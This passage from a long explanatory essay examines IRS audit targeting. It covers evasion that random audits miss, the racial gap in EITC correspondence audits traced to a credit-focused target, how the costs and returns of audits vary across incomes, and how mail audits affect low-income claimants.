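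The larger gap concerns partnerships and S corporations, private businesses that pay no corporate income tax and pass their profits through to the owners' returns. When the IRS randomly audits an owner, the examiner can check whether the owner reported the profit that the business allocated to them, but rarely checks the business's own records to see whether it understated that profit. These audits found only 4.6% of pass-through income missing, compared with 36.7% for sole proprietors, whose business records examiners do check. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations themselves, for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% of their net income missing. Pass-through businesses supply less than 5% of income for the bottom 90% of people and about 45% at the very top, so the profits that go unchecked belong mostly to the rich.

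The S corporation audits probably missed some evasion too. They found little wrong at large firms with owners in the top 0.1%. Yet very high-income owners of large firms were especially likely to use micro-captive insurance, in which a business pays deductible "premiums" to an offshore insurer that its owner also controls. An internal IRS review found that most of the arrangements disclosed to it were abusive.

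Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by the fixed cost of concealment. A shell company and an adviser might cost $50,000, which is worth paying to hide $1 million but not $2,000. The rich are also audited more often, so they gain more from evasion that an audit would miss.

### How much is missing?

In the random audits, the top 1% account for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding estimates of hidden offshore and pass-through income raises their share to 20.7% under cautious assumptions, 33.0% in the benchmark estimate and 44.2% at the high end. In the benchmark, unreported pass-through income is more than twice unreported offshore income.

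According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued that an earlier version of these estimates calculated total evasion with a method that had an "inherent upward bias" at the top. They did not dispute that random audits miss offshore and pass-through evasion.

Much of the argument was about how to scale up audit results to what the most thorough examiners would have found, which is about three times what the average examiner finds. The earlier estimates used nearly uniform multipliers. Auten and Splinter pointed out that a person with a large detected error more likely had a thorough examiner, and so needs less scaling up. Reck and colleagues replied that a person with a small detected error more likely had a less thorough examiner, and so needs more. If 10% of examiners find everything and 90% find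 a fifth, the average multiplier is 3.6, but the right one is 1 for the first kind of audit and 5 for the second, so a uniform multiplier overcorrects some people and undercorrects others. When Reck and colleagues tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, estimated evasion in the top 1% fell, and they accepted that their own estimates might be too high at the very top. The 2025 shares above leave this adjustment out, so they don't depend on who was right.

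They do depend on assumptions about pass-through income, which vary widely. In Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), Splinter defends his and Auten's way of distributing unreported income as consistent with special audit studies. Iselin and Reck (2024) object in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"* that random audits detect only about a third of estimated underreporting, and that there is no evidence the other two-thirds is spread across incomes in the same way. In a later draft, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Iselin and Reck*, they estimate that the top 1% misreport pass-through income at 0.3 to 1.0 times the rate of everyone else. Guyton and colleagues' benchmark assumes equal rates across incomes, the upper end of that range. The cautious figure of 20.7% therefore deserves at least as much weight as the benchmark, and it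 is still nearly double what the random audits found.

### Training a model on incomplete audits

Suppose a business owner owes $300,000 in tax on profits hidden in a partnership and another $2,000 because of a bad deduction. A random audit finds only the $2,000, which becomes the misreport amount in the training data. A regression model trained on that data predicts $2,000 for similar returns. Testing can't expose the mistake because the test returns come from the same kind of audit, and a model that ranked this owner first would score worse. More random audits of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong number.

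However, whether the number is wrong depends on how the agency uses it. Reck and colleagues note that random audits follow the same procedures as most ordinary audits of individuals. If the agency sends an ordinary examiner, $2,000 is a fair forecast of what that examiner will recover, and assigning more such examiners to wealthy people's returns won't recover the $300,000. The number is misleading when the agency is deciding whether to train specialists, examine the partnership along with the partner, or require new reports from banks.

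Some of this has changed since the audits that Guyton and colleagues studied. Foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS in 2014, which should make offshore income easier to find. But the IRS cut its audit rate for pass-through businesses by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%. Its most recent random audits of partnerships date from 1982.

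## How did a narrow audit target produce a racial gap?

Most of the evasion that random audits miss is by people with the highest incomes, so these audits are more reliable for the low and middle earners who claim the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues used them to study which kind of error the IRS sets out to find, a choice that comes before any model or budget. The IRS does not collect data on race or use it to select returns, and computers choose most of the EITC returns it audits. Yet Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They traced much of the gap to the IRS's decision to look for wrongly claimed credits rather than for all unpaid tax.

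The researchers had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 operational audits of those returns, and the 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They used the random audits to simulate the use of other audit targets.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people. They took the racial mix of first names from mortgage applications and the racial mix of surnames and neighborhoods from the Census Bureau. They counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black and classified joint returns by the primary filer.

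Write $B=1$ for a Black taxpayer and $B=0$ for anyone else, and $F$, $S$ and $G$ for the first name, surname and neighborhood. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the taxpayer is Black:

$$\frac{\Pr(B=1\mid F,S,G)}{\Pr(B=0\mid F,S,G)}=\frac{\Pr(B=1)}{\Pr(B=0)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(F\mid B=1)}{\Pr(F\mid B=0)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(S\mid B=1)}{\Pr(S\mid B=0)}\cdot\frac{\Pr(G\mid B=1)}{\Pr(G\mid B=0)}$$

About 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a given person is Black start at roughly 0.14. Suppose the person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black people are five times as likely as others to live in their neighborhood. The odds rise thirtyfold to about 4.1, a probability of 80%.

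Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three facts are independent among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. When the researchers used the neighborhood alone, which avoids the assumption, their estimates covered a wider range but still showed a large gap.

### A lower and an upper estimate

A probability is not a race, and treating it as one can bias the result. The researchers therefore calculated the gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. Let $b_i$ be the estimated probability that taxpayer $i$ is Black, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the IRS audited that person and 0 if not. The probabilistic estimate splits each person between the groups according to $b_i$:

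$$\hat D_p=\frac{\sum_i b_iY_i}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{\sum_i(1-b_i)Y_i}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}.$$

Suppose 100 taxpayers each have a 50% chance of being Black, and 50 of them are. The IRS audits four of the Black taxpayers and two of the others, so the true audit rates are 8% and 4%. The formula assigns half of every audit to each group, so its estimate of the gap is zero. It understates the gap whenever the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same $b_i$.

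The linear estimate, $\hat D_l$, is the difference between the two ends of a straight line fitted to audit rates as $b_i$ rises from 0 to 1. This method attributes to race the effects of anything else associated with a name or address. If the IRS audits more people in poor neighborhoods regardless of race, and more Black people live there, the line is too steep.

In a large sample, the two estimates relate to the true gap $D$ as follows:

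$$D_p=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B\mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)},\qquad D_l=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

The covariance in the formula for $D_p$ measures whether Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the formula for $D_l$ measures whether, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

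North Carolina's voter records made it possible to check this because most voters there report their race. Government economists matched about 2.5 million of them to tax records. Both covariances were positive, for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. The gap could also be measured directly from these records. After weighting to resemble the whole country, it was 1.28 percentage points for all taxpayers and 2.39 for EITC claimants, both between the national estimates. Voter records from six other states gave similar covariances.

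The check worked less well for people who don't claim the EITC. One covariance was indistinguishable from zero, and the weighted gap in North Carolina was 0.27 points, above the national upper estimate of 0.18, so the gap in this group may be somewhat larger than reported. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, which shares three authors with the audit study, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) warn that estimating race from names and addresses generally makes racial gaps look too small. This supports treating the probabilistic figures as conservative.

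### Most of the gap comes from letters to EITC claimants

| Taxpayers, 2014 | Black audit rate, lower estimate | Non-Black audit rate, lower estimate | Ratio | Black audit rate, upper estimate | Non-Black audit rate, upper estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24% | 0.43% | 2.9 | 1.71% | 0.36% | 4.7 |
| EITC claimants | 2.99% | 1.04% | 2.9 | 3.73% | 0.85% | 4.4 |
| Everyone else | 0.40% | 0.30% | 1.3 | 0.47% | 0.29% | 1.6 |

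"Lower" and "upper" refer to the size of the gap. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

In the researchers' preferred breakdown, over 70% of the gap comes from the IRS auditing Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often (about 32% do, compared with 17% of others, by the lower estimate) and the IRS audits claimants at over four times the rate of everyone else. The share that comes from differences among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%, depending on which group's claiming rate serves as the baseline.

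Correspondence audits account for nearly all of the gap. The IRS chooses Black and non-Black taxpayers for field and office audits at almost the same rate. Among EITC claimants, 78.5% of the gap comes from the Dependent Database, the automated program that would probably have picked the warehouse worker's return. The gap is widest among unmarried men who claim dependents, at more than four percentage points.

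### Changing the target

Black EITC claimants tend to understate their tax by more than other claimants do, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the IRS audits Black claimants more even when the amount of unpaid tax is similar. The researchers combined the results of random and operational audits, divided people into ten equal groups by how much tax they underreported, and found the gap in every group.

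They then tried different ways of selecting audits, treating the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population and picking 1.45% of them, close to the IRS's actual audit rate for EITC returns. One target was the total misreport amount. The other was the amount wrongly claimed through three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit, which helps with college costs. For each target they built an oracle and a random forest that predicts dollar amounts from the return and other records the IRS holds.

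| Selection | Black audit rate | Non-Black audit rate | Average underreporting per audit | Audits with a wrongly claimed dependent | Audits with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 2.99% | 1.04% | | | |
| All unpaid tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27.1% | 85.7% |
| All unpaid tax, model | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 3.6% | 83.9% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
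| Wrongly claimed credits, model | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33.1% | 31.4% |

The target determines which group faces more audits. A system that targets all unpaid tax audits Black claimants less often than others, while one that targets wrongly claimed credits audits them about twice as often or more. This holds for the oracles as well as the models, so imperfect prediction can't be the whole cause. The broader target wouldn't lead to more fruitless audits, since about 90% of the returns its model selected contained some underreporting, compared with 89% for the credit model.

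The researchers could not publish a direct test of the IRS's confidential formulas, so their evidence that IRS audit selection resembles the credit model is indirect, though fairly strong. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The credit model produces a racial gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.95. When the researchers scored all EITC returns for 2014, actual audit rates rose strongly with predicted credit errors and much less with predicted total underreporting.

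### Why the targets find different people

Suppose the warehouse worker claims a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year, and receives $5,000 in credits by mistake. A self-employed plumber earns $90,000 but reports $20,000, which avoids $15,000 in tax and brings in $3,000 of EITC. The plumber ranks first by all unpaid tax, with $18,000 against the worker's $5,000, but the worker ranks first by wrongly claimed credits, with $5,000 against the plumber's $3,000.

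The maximum credit limits how much anyone can wrongly claim, but unreported income has no such limit. The oracle for total tax therefore selects people with large businesses who report so little income that they appear to qualify for the EITC. The oracle for credits mostly selects returns with mistakes about children, because one disallowed child can wipe out several credits.

These errors vary by race. By the lower estimate, research examiners removed at least one dependent from 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. Among unmarried people who used the more favorable "head of household" filing status, examiners rejected that status for 33.5% of Black claimants and 19.3% of others. Underreporting of business income was about equally common, at 15.9% among Black claimants and 18.1% among others. But non-Black claimants were two and a half times as likely to be among the top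 5% of business underreporters by amount, and about four times as likely to be in the top 1%.

The rules for claiming children probably contribute to the gap. A man who lives with his unmarried partner and helps support her child generally can't claim the child, even though a stepfather could. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, so such rules block claims in more of their families. Elzayn and colleagues did not test this explanation. Congress writes the rules, but it does not require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other unpaid tax.

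### What the broader target would cost

Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost of auditing an EITC return at $369.70 if it has substantial business income, which they define as gross receipts above $25,000, and $23.09 if it doesn't. These figures cover only the pay of employees who work directly on the case, and leave out overhead, appeals, litigation and collection. The business audits need more hours and more senior examiners. About 7% of EITC claimants have substantial business income, and the IRS audits 0.96% of them, compared with 1.46% of other claimants.

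If the IRS moved from the credit model to the model for all unpaid tax and kept the number of audits the same, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. The annual cost would rise from $13 million to $134 million, and detected underreporting would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. The IRS would find about $15 more in underreporting for each extra dollar spent.

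Cost estimates based on ordinary audits might be too low, because many of those audits don't examine everything the new target would flag. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with the hours that examiners spend on random research audits, which raised the two costs to $263.51 and $1,110.90 per return. At those costs, the switch detected about $6 for each added dollar spent. Research audits are unusually thorough, so $6 is probably too low. Neither calculation measures how much of the detected money the IRS would collect.

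The gain disappears if the agency has no extra money. Audits chosen by the credit model find about $177 per dollar spent, while those chosen by the model for all unpaid tax find about $31. With only $13 million, the IRS could afford about a tenth of the broader model's audits, and that tenth would have to find 56% of the full set's total to match the credit model. The broader target is therefore a good use of additional funding, but under a strict money budget the IRS would probably go back to auditing mostly cheap cases.

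### Risk scores and missing fathers

The target and the true pattern of credit errors explain only part of the gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had claimed credits wrongly, the credit target would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while the credit model produces a gap of 1.75 points. Elzayn and colleagues looked at how the model's mistakes differ by race.

Let $c$ be the share of a group that the credit oracle would audit, $\nu$ the share of those people whom the model misses, and $\pi$ the share of everyone else whom the model picks. The group's audit rate is then

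$$c(1-\nu)+(1-c)\pi.$$

For Black claimants, $c$ is 2.31%, $\nu$ is 71.5% and $\pi$ is 2.24%. The model therefore audits 0.66% of them whom the oracle would also audit and 2.18% whom it would not. For other claimants, these two rates are 0.22% and 0.88%. About three-quarters of the model's racial gap comes from people the oracle would not have chosen. Many of them had still made mistakes, since 85.5% of the model's audits found some wrongly claimed credit, but their errors were not among the largest.

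The IRS's own risk measure shows a similar pattern. The Dependent Database estimates whether a claimed child fails the residence or relationship test. Among claimants whose children qualified, it wrongly flagged 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. Among those whose children did not qualify, it missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others. Both differences lead to more audits of Black claimants.

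When a mistake is more common in one group, even a score that is equally reliable for both groups will tend to flag more people there, rightly and wrongly, so uneven error rates alone don't prove that a score is faulty. By the rounded figures, about 64% of the flags on Black claimants were correct, compared with 50% for others. These results do show that an imperfect score can turn a moderate difference in how often claimants make mistakes into a larger difference in how often they are audited.

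Missing records may make this worse. To check whether a claimant is related to a child, the IRS uses birth records from the Social Security Administration. Those records lack the mother's Social Security number for about 15% of returns in both groups, but they lack the father's for 53.6% of Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of others'. A birth certificate is more likely to name the father if the parents are married. The data may therefore fail to show that an unmarried father who lives with his child and qualifies for the credit is related to the child, which would fit the especially large gap among unmarried men with dependents. But the researchers could not disclose how much weight the IRS gives to these records, so people outside the agency can't tell how many audits the missing numbers cause.

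A better model might shrink the gap without changing the target. Of the 20 most important inputs to the credit model, six were distributed very unevenly by race. When the researchers removed those six and retrained the model, it found about as much underreporting, and the racial gap was much smaller. The same six inputs might not matter in the IRS's model. Still, the IRS evidently saw room for improvement, since it told the Senate Finance Committee that it had changed how its scores use data on where children live (IRS, 2023).

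Predicting whether an error exists, instead of how large it is, had no consistent effect on the racial gap. In a 2023 draft, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimizing the no-change rate among the policies that raise the Black audit rate. In the later version, classification raised the Black audit rate relative to the rate for other taxpayers when the target was all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the target was credits. The income results for classifiers therefore don't carry over directly to race.

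### Did the 1997 bargain cause the gap?

Congress and the Clinton administration made EITC enforcement a priority long before anyone measured the racial gap. In 1997, the Treasury Department announced that taxpayers had claimed $4.4 billion more in EITC than they were entitled to on returns filed in early 1995, or 25.8% of the total EITC claimed on those returns.

That year's deal preserved the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement, and it came with funding. The IRS's *Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) Program Effectiveness and Program Management* (2002) reports that the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 allowed for $716 million over five years, which the IRS could spend only on EITC compliance. Some of it paid for outreach, but most went to enforcement. In those years the IRS began holding refunds while it audited EITC claims, and built the Dependent Database to detect the most common errors.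 The largest source of overpayments was children who did not qualify, most often because they had not lived with the claimant for long enough. The narrow target, the refund holds and the selection software all date from this campaign.

Audits soon shifted toward poorer taxpayers. In 2000, TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that tracks federal enforcement, reported that the IRS had audited 1.36% of simple returns with incomes of $25,000 or less, compared with 0.90% of all individual returns. TRAC named the EITC mandate as one cause of the shift.

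The bargain explains the number of EITC audits better than it explains which claimants are audited. In the simulations, changing the target reverses the gap even though the number of audits stays fixed. But the number also matters. If the IRS audited EITC claimants at the same overall rate as everyone else, 0.31%, and kept the present ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants, the gap across all taxpayers would fall from 0.81 percentage points to about 0.19, by the lower estimate. If the IRS instead kept the number of EITC audits and used the model for all unpaid tax, Black taxpayers' overall audit rate would be slightly below that of others. Either change would remove most of the gap, so the volume of audits and the choice of target each increase the other's effect.

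The special funding ended in 2002, but the credit target was still in place in 2014. ProPublica reported in 2018 that Republicans in Congress had kept up pressure over mistaken EITC payments, with no similar pressure over evasion by business owners. Nina Olson, then the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, objected that a dollar of credit paid in error costs the government no more than a dollar of tax lost on unreported business income, which she called "where the real money is."

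### Improper payments and real errors

Federal law requires agencies to estimate their improper payments, a category that includes wrongly paid credits but not tax that a plumber never reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* cites a Treasury estimate of $14.9 billion to $17.6 billion in improper EITC payments for fiscal 2017. Publishing such a large official figure every year gives Congress a reason to demand action. However, Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law only requires the IRS to do enough research audits to produce the estimate. The agency remains free to change the number of ordinary EITC audits. The rules can therefore explain why the IRS felt pressure to pursue credits, but they did not require it to do so.

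Real differences in credit errors are more likely to be part of the cause. Even if the IRS knew the true size of every claimant's credit error, targeting those errors would still produce a gap of 1.08 points, more than half the actual one. But these differences lead to more audits of Black claimants only because the IRS chooses to look for this type of error. The IRS also audits Black claimants more often than others who wrongly claim similar amounts of credits.

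The measured error rates may also depend on how well families can document their circumstances. In the IRS's study of 1999 returns, the share of EITC claims that should not have been paid was 27% or 31.7%, depending on what the agency assumed about people who did not appear for their audits. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to an audit. If the same is true of research audits, part of the measured difference in errors about children comes from this difference in response. The data don't show how large that part is.

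Some other explanations account for less of the gap. Leaving out audits that began because two people claimed the same child reduces the gap among EITC claimants only from 1.95 to 1.89 points. Comparing people with similar incomes, family types and methods of preparing their returns reduces it to 1.42. In a May 2023 letter to the Senate, then IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel said that dishonest tax preparers disproportionately work in minority communities. Accounting for whether people used a preparer made no difference to the gap, but the study could not separate honest preparers from dishonest ones, so it can't rule out that dishonest preparers contribute to the gap.

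### Cost or policy?

The simulations fix the number of audits and let the cost rise, so they isolate the effect of the target under generous funding. Elzayn and colleagues also ran a version closer to the IRS's actual situation, which held the cost roughly constant by keeping the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income at its current level. In this version, more Black claimants were selected under the target for all unpaid tax than in the earlier simulations, but still fewer than under the credit target or in the IRS's real audits. So cost contributes to the gap, but the choice of target also affects it when the mix of cheap and expensive cases stays the same.

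In another test, they ranked returns by expected recovery minus audit cost, and the racial pattern hardly changed. But this test is the $\lambda$ rule with $\lambda$ set to 1, and a tight budget would make $\lambda$ much higher. The researchers did not publish a version with a fixed dollar budget, the condition under which cost strongly affected how audits were distributed by income.

The target and the cost of audits are also hard to separate because one may have led to the other. The IRS can use cheap letters to ask where a child lived, but they often don't suit questions about a plumber's receipts. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* attributes the IRS's focus on the credit to both its high rate of improper payments and the short time each audit takes. An agency might choose the credit target because Congress demanded it, then keep it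 for years because a broader one would need examiners it doesn't have. The simulations can show how each target affects the people audited, but finding out why the IRS chose one would require its planning records.

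## Do cheap audits still pay once every cost and return is counted?

When Black and colleagues gave a simulated agency a fixed money budget and ranked cases by return on cost, it audited almost only lower earners. The experiment counted only examiners' time as a cost and only the error on the audited return as a benefit. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, counted more costs and more benefits, and their results seem to favor auditing higher earners. They estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median.

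The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Boning and colleagues studied only in-person audits and left out the correspondence audits that made low earners so cheap to check in the experiment.

### What an in-person audit costs and brings in

The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, combines two kinds of IRS records. Enforcement logs show how long each employee worked on each audit and how much revenue each step produced. Internal accounts add the costs that the logs miss, such as managers, staff benefits, paid hours not spent on audits, buildings and computers. Examiners' time on cases makes up only 20% of the total cost.

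An in-person audit of someone in the bottom half of the income distribution takes 28 hours on average and costs $5,218. In the top 0.1%, it takes 65 hours of more senior staff time and costs $15,170. The average audit initially brings in $2.17 per dollar spent, not far from the $1.80 that GAO once estimated for field audits. Revenue rises faster than cost as income increases, so the initial return per dollar goes from $0.96 in the bottom half, a slight loss, to $3.20 between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles and $6.29 in the top 0.1%.

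### Would additional audits pay as well?

These averages would overstate the value of further audits if the IRS had already taken the best cases. Boning and colleagues tested this using the 40% fall in audit rates between tax years 2010 and 2014. Suppose an agency does 100 audits that bring in $10,000 each on average, and then drops 40 of them. If the 40 were worth $4,000 each, the average for the remaining 60 rises to $14,000. If the average stays at $10,000, the dropped audits must also have been worth $10,000 on average.

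Revenue per hour of auditing stayed about level, both overall and within income groups. Boning and colleagues infer that restoring the lost audits would bring in about as much per audit as the IRS was already getting. CBO assumes in its forecasts that the IRS cuts its least productive work first, but these data show no sign of that for in-person audits. One possible reason is that IRS guidelines call for a balanced mix of cases by several criteria other than revenue. The inference holds only if nothing else changed the average. If many experienced examiners left in those years, for example, the loss of skill could have hidden a gain from dropping weak cases.

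Boning and colleagues also estimate that 27% of audit costs are fixed, so the extra audits in a large expansion would cost only 73% as much as average ones. Dividing the average returns by 0.73 raises them to $1.31 per dollar spent in the bottom half and $8.62 in the top 0.1%.

### What people pay in the years after an audit

An audit can also change what a person reports later. Boning and colleagues compared people in the random research audits with similar people whom the IRS had not audited. The audited group paid more tax throughout the 14 years of data. Discounted to the present, the extra payments came to 3.2 times what the original audit had raised.

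If an additional dollar of spending raises $r$ at first, and each of those dollars leads to $d$ more in later years, the total return is

$$r(1+d).$$

For the bottom half that is $1.31 \times 4.2$, or about $5.50.

| Income group | Average first return per dollar | First return on an additional dollar | Total, with later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | $1.31 | slightly above $5 |
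| 90th to 99th percentile | about $2.20 | about $3 | nearly $13 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $3.20 | about $4 | $18.20 |
| Top 0.1% | $6.29 | $8.62 | $36.00 |

(The entries marked "about" are calculated from the other figures in the same way.) The totals for the top 1% are the least certain. That group had too few random audits for a precise estimate, so Boning and colleagues assume that the multiplier of 3.2 holds there too. An earlier study by DeBacker and colleagues found no lasting gain from auditing the top fifth of earners. People with unusually high incomes in one year tend to earn less afterwards, audited or not, and Boning and colleagues argue that the earlier study found no gain because its method counted some of that decline as an effect of the audit.

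In these estimates, later compliance multiplies the initial revenue from an audit by roughly the same factor for everyone, so it widens the existing gap in returns between auditing the rich and auditing the poor. In-person audits of poorer people initially bring in barely enough to cover their cost, so whether they are worth much depends on later compliance.

The multiplier comes from random audits but is applied to revenue from audits of people the IRS suspected. An ordinary audit might recover five times as much as a random one without changing later behavior five times as much, in which case the totals are too high. The totals could also be too low, because the estimate leaves out people who were never audited but report more honestly because others were.

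### Counting the taxpayer's side

Boning and colleagues then brought in the burden on the taxpayer, using a measure called the marginal value of public funds (MVPF). For an audit, it is the amount the taxpayer would pay to avoid the audit, divided by the government's net revenue. In simplified form, with $R$ for the total revenue per dollar of audit spending and $h$ for the taxpayer's time and other costs,

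$$\text{MVPF} \approx \frac{R+h}{R-1}.$$

A lower number means that raising a dollar does less harm. When $h$ is zero, a return of $5.50 gives 1.22 and a return of $13 gives 1.08. Both numbers rise when survey estimates of the burden are included. The 2023 working paper put the cost to taxpayers at $1.40 per net dollar raised in the bottom half and $1.13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, but a 2024 manuscript revised these figures.

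The measure makes it possible to compare audits with other ways of raising money. Raising tax rates on high earners typically does more harm per dollar than raising them on low earners, but the reverse is true of audits. A government that wants to spare the poor and one that only wants to raise money with the least harm per dollar would therefore both start by auditing high earners.

But the MVPF does not distinguish between tax that someone evaded and a credit that someone lost by mistake. Either way, the taxpayer loses a dollar and the government gains one. An analyst who thinks the second is worse has to add that judgment separately, by weighting each dollar according to who lost it.

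### Why the two studies disagree

| | Fixed-budget experiment | In-person audit study |
|---|---|---|
| Audits covered | Letters and in-person audits | In-person audits only |
| Costs | Examiners' time | Staff time plus overhead |
| Cost gap | Up to 41 times, top tenth against the cheapest kind | About 3 times, top 0.1% against the bottom half |
| Average or marginal | Average cost per group, with returns ranked one by one | Average returns, then returns to an expansion |
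| Later compliance | Not counted | 3.2 times the first revenue |
| Source of recoveries | Errors found in random research audits | Revenue from ordinary audits |

Differences in the type of audit probably explain most of the conflict. Larger recoveries can easily outweigh a threefold difference in cost, but seldom a 41-fold one. The people audited also differ. Someone with a low reported income who is audited in person is more likely to be someone like the plumber who reports only $20,000 than someone like the warehouse worker. The $5 return therefore can't be used to estimate what letters to EITC families bring in.

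Overhead explains less, because adding it doesn't change the order of the audits in the in-person study. Total cost there is about 5.1 times the examiners' pay at both ends of the income scale, presumably because overhead was spread roughly in line with staff time. Overhead may matter more for audits by letter. GAO's full cost of $274 is about twelve times the $23 in examiner pay that Elzayn and colleagues estimated for most EITC audits, but the two figures cover different sets of audits, so the comparison is rough. Even at $274 each, 55 audits by letter cost the same as one audit in the top 0.1%.

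The two studies also measure different things, so both results can be right. Boning and colleagues averaged returns over everyone the IRS had chosen to audit in an income group, while a ranking is used to find the individual cases with the highest predicted returns. Suppose audits of low earners return $1 per dollar spent on average, but one in fifty returns $30. An agency going by the average would probably leave the group alone, while an agency with a good predictive ranking would audit the one in fifty.

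The size of the experiment's returns remains unexplained. Even divided by five for overhead, they come to about $30 per dollar spent, compared with an actual average of $2.17 for in-person audits. Better targeting, the low cost of letters, and the assumption that a letter recovers everything a line-by-line audit would find could each explain part of the difference. Boning and colleagues avoid the last problem by taking costs and revenue from the same audits, but neither study separates the three causes. Researchers could test this directly by rerunning the ranking with a letter and a visit as separate options for each tax return, each with its own cost and likely recovery.

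GAO estimates that letters bring in about $7 per dollar spent, which gives a rough idea of how such a test might turn out. If only initial revenue is counted, audits of the top 0.1% of earners return about as much per dollar as letters, while audits of those between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles return less. Most audits of high earners beat letters only if revenue from later compliance is included, and a fair comparison would have to include it for letters too.

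### What happens after a letter

Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, followed people for years after the IRS audited them by mail. They used EITC returns that the IRS had flagged as risky between 2008 and 2015. The IRS audits some flagged returns and passes over others with similar scores, partly because the number of returns coming in varies during the filing season. The researchers compared about 510,000 audited returns with 980,000 similar unaudited ones.

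Slightly more than half of the audits ended in a denial because the letter never arrived or nobody answered it. Black and colleagues, citing the study's 2018 version, put the share at up to 75% when insufficient replies are included. Only 20% to 24% ended with the IRS accepting the claim or the taxpayer signing an agreement to give it up. Just over 90% of the people audited lost the entire credit.

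A year later, about 65% of the unaudited group claimed the EITC, and the rate among audited people was roughly 30 percentage points lower. Many audited people had stopped filing tax returns. Audited people's refunds fell by $1,700 to $1,800 on average that year. Over seven years, the cumulative loss averaged $5,200 for those who had reported self-employment income and $7,000 for those who had reported only wages.

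The effects on work were smaller. The share of people with a wage form from an employer fell by 2.5 percentage points among wage earners and by 1 point among the self-employed, and the difference faded after the first year. Wages reported on tax returns fell by much more, but Guyton and colleagues could not tell how much of that drop came from people working less and how much came from people no longer reporting their wages.

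An agency could count all of this as a success. The average wage earner in the sample had claimed about $3,500 of EITC, so a 90% denial rate saves about $3,150 per letter. Adding the $7,000 reduction in later refunds brings the total to about $10,150, or $37 for each dollar of GAO's full cost. That is as much as Boning and colleagues' highest estimate for the top 0.1%. The government saves less than this because other taxpayers later claimed some of the same children, which offset about a third of the fall in EITC claims in the first year. Even so, counting later behavior makes letters look more profitable.

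### How much of the saving is real?

Some of the people who stopped claiming probably had no right to the credit. Only 45% of those who reported wages and no self-employment income had a wage form from an employer. According to the working paper's abstract, most of the drop was in claims that the IRS might have flagged anyway. When someone else claims the child instead, that person may be the parent who was entitled to the credit all along.

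Other evidence suggests that letters also drive away eligible families. People who proved their claim and received the credit were still about 10% less likely to claim it the next year than the unaudited group. These people aren't a random subset, so the figure is only suggestive, but the IRS correcting their mistakes doesn't easily explain it. After a denial, the taxpayer has to file an extra form to claim the credit again, and some tax software can't send that form electronically. Filing also fell among people whose employers had withheld tax from their pay, some of whom may have given up refunds of their own money.

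The letters also do not work best on the riskiest claimants. Guyton and colleagues found that people whose returns were most likely to be picked for audit were also the most likely to keep claiming after one. They warn that studies of random audits may not describe the people the IRS selects, which is also a reason for caution about the multiplier of 3.2.

They also cite studies by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, indicating that many people audited by mail may not know it. The service says the IRS makes no second contact before it disallows a claim. Guyton and colleagues instead describe several notices over about six months, so the two may be counting contacts differently. More notices would not help a family whose address on file is out of date.

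### The frozen refund

In the wage-earner sample, the refund that the IRS held during the audit averaged about $5,700, or four months' income. The IRS typically sends its first letter four to eight weeks after the return is filed, and the audit stays open for about six months if the taxpayer doesn't respond. The National Taxpayer Advocate warned in a 2019 report, which Black and colleagues quote, that low-income people often need the refund for rent, car repairs or healthcare, and that any delay can cause hardship.

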